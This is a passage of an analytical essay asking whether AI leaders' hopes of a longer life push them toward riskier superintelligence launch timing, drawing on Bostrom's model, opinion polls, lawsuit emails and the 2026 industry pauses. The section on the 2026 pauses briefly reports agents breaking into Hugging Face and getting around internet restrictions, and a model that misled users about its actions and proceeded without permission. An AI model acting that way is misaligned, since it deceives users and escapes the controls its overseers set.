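The next table compares the two assumptions. The rising hazard grows by about 7.5 percent per year of age, which fits GeoRank's world figures for how many people aged 30 and 70 die within ten years.

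| Age | Average years left | Best wait, constant hazard | Best wait, rising hazard | Risk at launch, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 | 11 years | 21 years | 5% |
| 40 | 39 | 9 years | 17 years | 8% |
| 50 | 30 | 7 years | 13 years | 12% |
| 60 | 22 | 5 years | 10 years | 18% |
| 70 | 16 | 3 years | 6 years | 27% |
| 80 | 10 | Under a year | 3 years | 37% |
| 90 | 6 | None | None | 50% |

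With realistic death rates, the gap between the young and the old is wider. A 30-year-old is so unlikely to die in the next two decades that she can wait for the risk to fall to 5 percent.

Most heads of the leading AI companies are middle-aged. In late 2026 Altman is 41, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is 42, Amodei is 43, Hassabis is 50 and Musk is 55. By world life expectancy figures, the three youngest have a little under 40 years left, close to Bostrom's average for everyone alive. The median adult in the world is probably in their early forties too. If every adult voted for the launch date that best suited their own lifespan, the winning date would be near the one that suits Altman or Amodei, so age doesn't explain why developers might want to move faster than the public.

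Senior politicians are often much older. Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, so the best wait would be about three years for Trump and five for Xi. In September 2025, an open microphone in Beijing picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin, both then 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. They were not talking about AI. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that Trump's stated reason for opposing more regulation is the race with China.

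### Wealth, health and expectations

Wealth should make developers more patient than the public. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that, at age 40, the richest 1 percent of American men could expect to live about 47 more years and the poorest 1 percent about 33, a gap of 14.6 years. With a constant hazard, the best wait is 10.7 years for the rich man and 7.8 years for the poor man.

Rich people's lives also have less room to improve. Suppose two people each have 40 years left and discount later years at 3 percent. One expects superintelligence to make life 20 percent better, and the other expects it to make life five times as good. The first should wait 9.5 years for it and the second only 4.7. So a billionaire who considers only his own lifespan and comfort should be more cautious than most people.

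Seriously ill people have more reason to favor an early launch, but only if cures follow soon after it. A patient who can expect two more years of life and discounts at 3 percent should prefer launching to never launching at any risk below 94 percent, if a successful launch would cure her at once and give her the 1,400 years. If the cure took ten years to reach her, the limit would drop to under 8 percent, because she would have less than a 1 percent chance of living to receive it. For someone with 9 years left, the same delay lowers the limit from 78 percent to 47 percent. If powerful AI takes the 5 to 10 years that Amodei forecasts to produce the treatments, many of the people with the strongest apparent reason to hurry would die before the treatments arrived.

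What people expect from AI can matter more than their age or money. In the standard example, the best wait is twice as long for someone who expects a successful launch to bring 60 years of life instead of 1,400. Belief in the full cure is common in the circles that produced the AI companies and unusual elsewhere. Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* describes a 2013 telephone survey of 2,012 Americans in which only a quarter thought the average American would live to 120 by 2050. More than half had never heard of radical life extension.

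The same survey found that 79 percent thought everyone who wanted such treatments should be able to have them, while 66 percent expected that only the wealthy would. Doubt about access should make little difference to people who consider only their expected years of life. For someone with 40 years left and a one-in-ten chance of getting the 1,400 years, the best wait is 11.5 years, only two years longer than for someone who is sure of treatment. Few people who doubted they would get treatment would find this calculation persuasive.

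Developers can also gain in ways unrelated to lifespan. Bostrom mentions profit, influence and glory as reasons some people might want AGI sooner than their health alone would justify. A founder gets these only if their own company succeeds, but would benefit just as much from a longer life if a competitor made it possible.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Bostrom thinks that poor and miserable people, as well as the old and the sick, should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose if it fails. He then considers prioritarian weighting, which gives extra moral weight to benefits that go to the worse off. A prioritarian would favor a poor person over a rich one even if both benefited equally, so this weighting is separate from the idea that a poor person gets more out of $100 than a rich one.

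Suppose 90 percent of people have 55 years left to live and the other 10 percent have 9. In the standard example, average life expectancy is highest if the launch is 10.4 years away. If each year gained by the short-lived group counts three times, the best launch date is 7.6 years away. This 2.8-year difference matters, but it is smaller than the difference between the best dates for someone who expects a 1,400-year life and someone who expects a 60-year one.

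Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their youth isn't a reason to prefer a later launch. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

It is harder to say whether an old person is worse off than a young one. An 80-year-old has less time ahead but has already had 80 years. Bostrom doesn't think that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment and at 50 with it, when there is only one dose. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

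He finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. The people in rich countries with the shortest expected lifespans are those now around 80. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. Giving priority to shorter lives therefore favors a somewhat earlier launch in rich countries. In poor countries the result is unclear, because so many children there die young.

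### The "full cup"

The opposite conclusion follows if a human life is complete at about 70, so that dying earlier is bad but living much longer adds little. The young then have the most to lose from a failed launch, since most of them would otherwise reach 70, and the old have little to gain or lose. Bostrom accepts that anyone who held this view should want a significantly later launch.

At the death rates in the table, a 30-year-old can expect to live about 36.6 of the 40 years before her seventieth birthday. A perfect launch would raise that to 39.4. If only those years count, she should accept a risk of at most 7 percent over never launching, compared with 97 percent in Bostrom's simplest model. If the launch also made life twice as good, her limit would be 54 percent.

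Bostrom thinks the full-cup view confuses age with problems that now come with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of independence. People may see little point in living to 110 in that condition. If superintelligence restored their health, and their friends and family were still alive, he sees no reason a year of life should lose its value because the person was born 70 years earlier.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that years after 70 are worthless, but a weaker reply to the more common belief that dying at 20 is worse than dying at 80. Someone can want everyone to live healthily for centuries and still think that the young should reach 70 before anyone gambles on living longer.

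Bostrom also points out that very old people usually want to keep living. He cites *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998). The researchers asked 414 patients at four academic medical centers how much time they would give up for better health. On average, patients valued a year in their current state as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of the year, while 6 percent would prefer two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current state.

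The patients' relatives and other representatives often misjudged how much patients valued their remaining time, and one in five underestimated it by three months or more. Patients still alive a year later were even less willing to trade time for health. Tsevat suspected that people adapt to conditions they would once have thought unbearable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*.

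The study counts against the full-cup view, but it also weakens part of Bostrom's case for haste. People who would barely give up a month of life for excellent health don't regard their present lives as nearly worthless. On average, their answers imply that perfect health would make life only about 1.24 times as good. Nobody asked them whether they would gamble for centuries of extra life, and they might still do so, but they had more to lose than an outsider might assume.

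### How long people want to live

In Pew's 2013 survey, 56 percent of Americans said they would not want treatments that slowed aging and let them live "to at least 120 years old", and 38 percent said they would. Interest was lower among people aged 50 and over (34 percent) than among younger adults (42 percent), although the older group would need the treatments sooner. Yet 68 percent thought that most other people would want them.

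In September 2025, Pew asked 8,750 adults a more open question: "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) reports the average answer as 91. The full results, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025), show that only 6 percent chose an age from 101 to 120 and another 5 percent chose 121 or more. The form accepted no answer above 200, so respondents could not choose 1,400 years.

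Taken literally, these answers imply a much lower acceptable risk than Bostrom's figures do. A 40-year-old who expects to reach 80 and wants to reach 91 would gain 11 years, so even a guarantee of living to exactly 91 would justify at most a 22 percent risk of immediate death.

But people may have answered with ordinary old age in mind. The 2025 question didn't mention health, and the 2013 one described slower aging, not a return to youth. Someone who pictures 30 years in a nursing home could reasonably refuse to live to 120 and still accept a treatment that made her 25 again. If people did answer this way, the polls understate demand for the rejuvenation Bostrom has in mind, but they still don't support the claim that most people secretly want to gamble for it.

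### What people want from AI

Americans are much closer to agreement on the pace of AI. In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right, and 2 percent thought it was too slow (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In an Associated Press-NORC poll in late September, 64 percent answered "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

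Polls provide only weak evidence that older people are the most impatient for AI, which we would expect if people judged it mainly by its effect on their own lifespan. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found that between 61 and 65 percent of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. The September poll found a gap in the expected direction, with 70 percent of people under 30 worried about the speed, compared with 60 percent of those 60 and over. A YouGov poll for The Economist (2026), conducted from May 29 to June 1, found the opposite pattern, with 28 percent of adults under 45 saying the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults.

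Even the oldest respondents mostly wanted AI to slow down. They were probably thinking of things other than a cure for aging. A 58-year-old truck driver told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten people in that poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

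Small differences in wording also affect the results. YouGov's poll at the end of May found that 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 71 percent less than three weeks earlier. The three answers in the earlier poll add up to 100 percent, which suggests that it left out people who weren't sure. A change of a few points between polls is therefore weak evidence that opinion has changed.

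Fewer polls ask about superintelligence itself. In one, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building it under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. A campaign group has an interest in such results, but neutral pollsters have found similar ones. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

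In April 2025 Pew compared a survey of 5,410 American adults with one of 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

| Expectation over the next 20 years | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
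| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |

Medicine was one of the areas where the public was most hopeful, yet fewer than half expected AI to improve it. Most of the experts were not company leaders, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what Altman or Amodei expects. Still, the comparison fits the arithmetic above, since developers and the public can want very different launch dates even with the same life expectancy, because only developers expect a large personal benefit. Experts may be right about the benefits because they know more about the technology, or too hopeful because they chose to work on it.

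None of these polls included a question about what risk of death people would accept for a much longer life. They show that Americans dislike the current pace, but they provide no number to use in Bostrom's model. They also cover only one country, while a launch would affect everyone.

### Consent

In a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Haggstrom argued that nobody should take such a risk on humanity's behalf without its informed consent. He admits that asking for everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, since somebody would always refuse. He therefore asks for "a solid majority of the world's population". Bostrom's paper says nothing about consent, and Haggstrom considers this a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". (At 58, Haggstrom should want an earlier launch than Altman if age were what decided people's views.)

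The omission is clear in Bostrom's comparison with surgery. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and one patient can refuse without stopping others from accepting, but with superintelligence nobody can have the operation unless everyone does.

Supporters of haste can reply that people don't consent to delay either. An 80-year-old with heart failure might accept a 30 percent risk, but if the majority votes to wait, she will probably die without getting the choice. Requiring consent to launch but not to wait assumes that waiting is the safe default, which it isn't for her.

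That is a good reason to count her vote, but not to launch without holding a vote. Even for someone who sees no moral difference between killing and failing to save, a delay leaves more room to correct a mistake. Voters who wait can still approve a launch a year later, although lives will be lost in that year, but they can't reverse a launch that kills everyone.

Under Haggstrom's majority rule, if 60 percent of people voted to launch, more than three billion would face the risk against their will or without a say. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and they have the most years to lose but would presumably have no vote. It is also unclear what informed consent could mean while experts disagree about whether the risk is 1 percent or 90 percent.

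No existing institution could hold such a vote, so in practice the decision would fall to governments or the companies. In the February 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly.

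## Whether personal hopes shape developers' decisions

Without a global vote, the heads of a few companies will largely decide how fast to build superintelligence and how much risk to take. Several of them would like to live much longer. If that wish makes them hurry or underrate the danger, everyone else has a reason to trust their judgment less.

### What would show an effect

The suspicion that personal hopes shape developers' decisions would be well supported if people with strong hopes of a longer life accepted more risk from AI than otherwise similar people. It would also be supported if developers cited that hope as a reason for deciding to go faster, for example in an internal email or under oath.

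Comparing developers who hope AI will extend their lives with those who don't is difficult, because anyone who expects AI to cure aging also expects it to be extremely powerful, and so has more reason to fear it. A change in one person would be better evidence, for example if a founder learned that he was dying and then wanted to skip safety tests. Nobody seems to have reported such a case.

A developer's caution isn't evidence that they lack hopes of life extension. The models of Jones and Bostrom imply that someone who hopes to live for centuries also has more to lose in a catastrophe. The hope mainly gives a selfish person a reason to want superintelligence eventually.

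Wishful thinking about the risk could do more harm than the hope of a longer life. In the standard example, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. A developer with 40 years left to live who wrongly believes that it starts at 20 percent would wait eight months instead of 9.4 years, and launch at a true risk of 47 percent. His bias could endanger everyone and also work against his own interests, since his chance of reaching the long life would drop from 64 percent to about 52 percent.

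### What developers say about themselves

Altman has answered the question more directly than most. In CNN's *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), the journalist Kara Swisher asked whether his interest in longevity came from wanting to live longer or from science fiction. "I think kind of all of the above," he said, before turning to health care. CNN posted the interview in May 2026, but he mentions recently turning 40, which dates it to 2025. He said 40 was traditionally about the halfway point of life and he "felt okay about that", although he assumed he would live well past 80 if things went well. He hoped to die quickly and painlessly when he was very old.

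He has also become less enthusiastic about uploading. In 2018 he assumed that a computer would one day hold his mind, but he told Swisher that he was very skeptical and worried about being mistreated in a simulation for eternity. He may have played down his wish to live forever after his "all of the above" answer, when Swisher brought up the stereotype of the narcissistic technology founder who has that wish. Still, the hopes he expressed were mild, and he didn't connect them to the pace of AI.

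In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman gave a personal reason for starting OpenAI that is closer to ambition than to fear of death. He said that building AGI and making it a force for good would be one of the most "exciting, interesting, impactful, positive things anybody could ever do".

Amodei comes nearest to giving survival as a reason for speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls for slowing down, but in it he writes, "I feel the urgency personally." His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he said it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, and he brought up his father's death in reply. Since an earlier cure can no longer help his father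 and he has already survived the cancer, the experience seems to have made him want faster medicine for other people, rather than making him hope to escape death himself.

Kurzweil best fits the suspicion that personal hopes shape developers' decisions. He has spent decades trying to live long enough to benefit from the technology he predicts, and he has worked on AI at Google since 2012. He declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He objected that its criterion was vague and that those who paused might fall behind those who didn't. He also cited AI's benefits in medicine and other fields. But he didn't mention his own lifespan, and he doesn't decide when Google releases a model.

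### Emails and testimony from Musk v. Altman

Private messages are better evidence than interviews, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to impress the public. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of them available. (The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.)

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk similarly testified in court that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

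By 2017 OpenAI's founders were arguing about money and control. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a for-profit company in which Musk would hold a bare majority and each of them 11 percent, according to Local News Matters. Musk wanted control, but Altman testified that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Altman to ask whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

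Brockman also kept private notes, which the judge quoted when she sent the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026). In them he asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. Altman said OpenAI adopted the for-profit structure because it could not otherwise have raised the money it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

The published emails and reported testimony are full of rivalry, control and money, but nobody in them gives a longer life as a reason to go faster. This is moderately good evidence that hope for a longer life played little part in founding OpenAI. It would be stronger if the lawyers had been looking for that hope, but they were arguing about whether Altman had betrayed a charity, and they treated his stake in Retro as a financial conflict. Testimony also calls for some caution. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About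 ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman agreed that he had heard people say so.

### Surveys and forecasts

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey on the preferred pace of AI, with answers from 2,778 published AI researchers. They asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster. Researchers are therefore much more in favor of speed than the American public, but the question was about humanity, not the respondents' own lives. No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they hope AI will save them from aging and then compared their answers with the risk they would accept. Such a survey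 would be cheap and would test the claim more directly than any evidence available now.

Forecasts provide an indirect test. If people's hopes distorted their judgment, they might predict that the technology would arrive just in time to save them. The computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues who expected uploading tended to predict it for around their own seventieth birthdays, and the writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for the pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of it. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the forecaster's age.

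This counts against a simple kind of wishful thinking, but not decisively. A date 15 to 25 years ahead is also within the expected lifetime of anyone under about 55, so the younger forecasters could have been wishful without the data showing it.

### Yudkowsky and Musk

Yudkowsky changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed while remaining opposed to death. In 1996, aged 17, he wrote that he had had enough of a world in which 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted the singularity as soon as possible. He founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to help bring it about. Over the next few years he came to believe that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. His brother's death in 2004, at the age of 19, deepened his hatred of death. He still hopes for a very long life and has signed up for cryonics, but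 he wants governments to halt AI development.

His hope of living forever led him to favor building AGI quickly when he thought the risk was low and halting it when he thought the risk was high. He is only one person, and he has never had billions of dollars at stake, so his case can't show how people in general behave. But it rules out the idea that a strong wish to live forever always makes people reckless.

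In a March 2022 interview with Business Insider, Elon Musk said that we shouldn't try to make people live for a very long time, because most people never change their minds and so society would stagnate. He also said that he wasn't afraid of dying. He founded xAI the following year, and called aging a "very solvable problem" only later. Unless he was hiding his real wishes in 2022, a hope of living for centuries doesn't explain why he started the company.

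Elon Musk's fear of AI gave him another reason to stay away from it. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* reports that he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20 percent, and that he testified that he feared a "Terminator outcome". Rivalry explains his conduct better, since he helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google, then founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

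### The pauses of 2026

AI companies changed their pace of development several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of what they do as well as what they say. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Pressure to slow down grew over the summer. In July, an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company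 said that the risks of testing models internally grow as the models become more capable (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*).

In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk agreed, and Hassabis did so more cautiously. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift toward safety would have downsides, but thought it worthwhile to keep up confidence in American AI companies.

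Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in tests the model had sometimes misled users about what it had done and had gone ahead with tasks without permission. Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users.

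On November 30 Amodei published a second essay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and was moving more than a hundred additional technical staff to safety and related work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The table compares each decision with the two motives.

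| Decision | Fits a wish for a long life? | Fits commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (February) | Only if it feared less careful rivals or a long delay | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | Yes, as protection against catastrophe | Partly, since another escape would hurt its reputation |
| Amodei calls for slowing and Altman agrees (September) | Yes | Partly, since rivals would slow down too |
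| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Says little either way | Yes, since customers don't want a deceptive agent |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Yes | Partly, since it gains trust but loses time |

The February decision points most clearly to rivalry. A competitor's cure would work just as well, so someone who only wanted to be cured would have no reason to make a pause depend on who was ahead, unless they thought competitors were more likely to kill everyone. Anthropic's leaders may have had that concern about competitors, since they have long argued that careful developers should stay at the front.

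The November delay is too short to reveal much about anyone's hopes. At world-average death rates, a 43-year-old such as Amodei has roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying in any six weeks, so even a man of that age desperate to live for centuries could accept such a delay for a tiny gain in safety. He could also easily accept a two-year delay. If he put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent, the delay would only have to lower it by about half a percentage point to improve his own chances of survival.

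In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. If this means a 25 percent chance that everyone dies, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, then by Bostrom's formula a 43-year-old who wants only to maximize his own years of life should want to wait about 12 years before launch. If he also discounts later years at 3 percent and expects life after the launch to be twice as good, the best wait is a little over five years. It drops to about two years only if he expects life to be five times as good.

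At least on these assumptions, wanting to live longer would make a man of Amodei's age more patient than Amodei is. He may expect safety research to achieve a lot quickly, but he also gives reasons unrelated to his lifespan. He believes authoritarian states would catch up during a full pause, and he wants sick people to get treatments soon. Money also matters, and Quartz noted that he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in his January 2026 essay.

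OpenAI has gone further in its public statements. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on November 30, Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They want limits, which could loosen as safety improves, on how far it can exceed human intelligence. The same day, Altman wrote that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Someone who cared only about escaping old age might well prefer a long life under an AI's control to dying free at 85, so Altman and Brockman's statement is some evidence against that motive, although making it required no sacrifice.

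### Whether the pauses cost the companies anything

A pause is better evidence of sincere concern if it hurts the developer's business. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Skeptics doubt that personal hopes shape developers' decisions. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one common reading of the September essay, although he chooses to take Amodei at his word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and announced the delay eleven days later. The models Anthropic was selling came out on schedule, and nobody outside the company can check the training run's original date.

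Tech Trenches acknowledges a good reason to think the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. It listed the possible loss of ground to competitors as a risk to investors. The share price rose by about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't show whether investors thought the delay was good for business.

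Commercial interest, fear of catastrophe and the wish for a long life often give developers reason to make the same decision. For example, a stolen model or an uncontrolled agent would seriously harm a company's finances as well as everyone's safety. Observers could separate these motives only if a developer gave up something large that it could never recover, and none of the pauses so far has required that.

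### What psychology can add

Medicine has the best evidence that personal interests affect expert judgment. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 27 percent more likely than others to report that it worked. The gifts involved can be tiny. Colette DeJong and colleagues looked at nearly 280,000 American doctors in 2016 and found that those who had accepted even one meal from a drug's maker, usually worth under $20, prescribed that drug more often. (Doctors who already liked the drug may have been more willing to go to the meal.)

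People are also bad at noticing the effect in themselves. In a 2001 survey of trainee doctors, 61 percent said that drug companies' promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16 percent believed the same of other doctors.

Experiments show that people can be biased in this way without lying. In 1995 Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's award. When students knew which side they would represent before reading the file, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600. Among students who learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. The first group had evidently read the evidence in a way that suited their side, even though an accurate prediction would have earned them more.

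Hopes about health can affect how people judge evidence. In a 1992 study, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva for a made-up enzyme condition. Students who got bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished and were more likely to repeat it.

These findings apply well to a founder's money and reputation, but less well to his hope of a long life. The doctor who accepts a meal gets the benefit while his patient bears the risk, but a developer would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. That gives him a reason to be accurate, although Babcock's students had such a reason too. Doctors also sometimes see the results of their prescriptions, whereas nobody has observed how often a superintelligence turns out badly. With so little feedback, a developer's wishes have more room to affect his estimate of the risk.

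Other research deals directly with the fear of death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their culture's values more strongly, because belonging to something lasting comforts them. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, then all judge an essay that praises or criticizes their country. A 2010 review of 277 such experiments found a moderate average effect.

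In Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on terror management theory with about 2,200 participants. Thinking about death made almost no difference to how participants judged the essays they read, even when the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory objected that many of the laboratories had tested too few people, but the result makes the older findings much less trustworthy.

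Even if the effect is real, it is a poor guide to AI developers' decisions. Defending one's country against a critical essay is very different from accepting a risk of extinction to avoid old age, and a few minutes of writing about death is a weak substitute for decades of wanting to defeat it. The theory is also nearly useless here because one could use it to predict either that a founder who fears death would rush to build something that outlives him or that he would become more conservative.

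### Haggstrom's charge of motivated reasoning

After Bostrom's 2026 paper appeared, Haggstrom worried that it would encourage Amodei. He wrote that Amodei was intelligent enough to see the flaws in Bostrom's reasoning, but that high intelligence is "no reliable vaccine against motivated reasoning". He had in mind "glory and ambition" more than money. He based this mainly on the closing lines of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he thought Amodei cast himself as a kind of superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. He did not suggest that Amodei wanted to save his own life.

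The AGI developer Ben Goertzel makes a similar charge in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), where he attributes Amodei's call to slow down partly to "civilized self-deception". The other critic thinks Amodei is fooling himself into going fast, while Goertzel thinks he is fooling himself when he says he wants to go slowly. Both charges are hard to test, and Goertzel has motives of his own, since he builds AI and co-founded a longevity venture.

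Amodei's conduct since then fits Haggstrom's charge only in part. He called for a slowdown about seven months after Bostrom's paper, which would be surprising if the paper had spurred him on. In December, however, Haggstrom (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismissed the 14-day wait as hopelessly small. He calculated that if six more generations of models led to disaster, the waits would add up to 84 days. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever competitors do.

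The usual reply to a charge like Haggstrom's is that pointing out someone's motive doesn't refute their argument. If Bostrom's formula is right, it is still right when a founder who fears dying uses it, and Haggstrom's own objections about consent and future generations would stand even if Amodei had no ambition. This reply is correct for any claim outsiders can check for themselves.

Developers' motives matter more where others have to rely on their judgment. Amodei believes that Anthropic can build powerful AI safely and promises that it will stop if it can't. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz can find no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects to notice in time if he is wrong. When a claim comes without reasons, it is fair to ask what the speaker stands to gain from believing it, whether money, fame or several hundred more years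 of life.

This question might matter less if outside evaluators had full access, because they could check the safety work directly. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give such evaluators the same kind of access employees have. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has fully kept that promise yet, partly because each wants to protect its commercial secrets.
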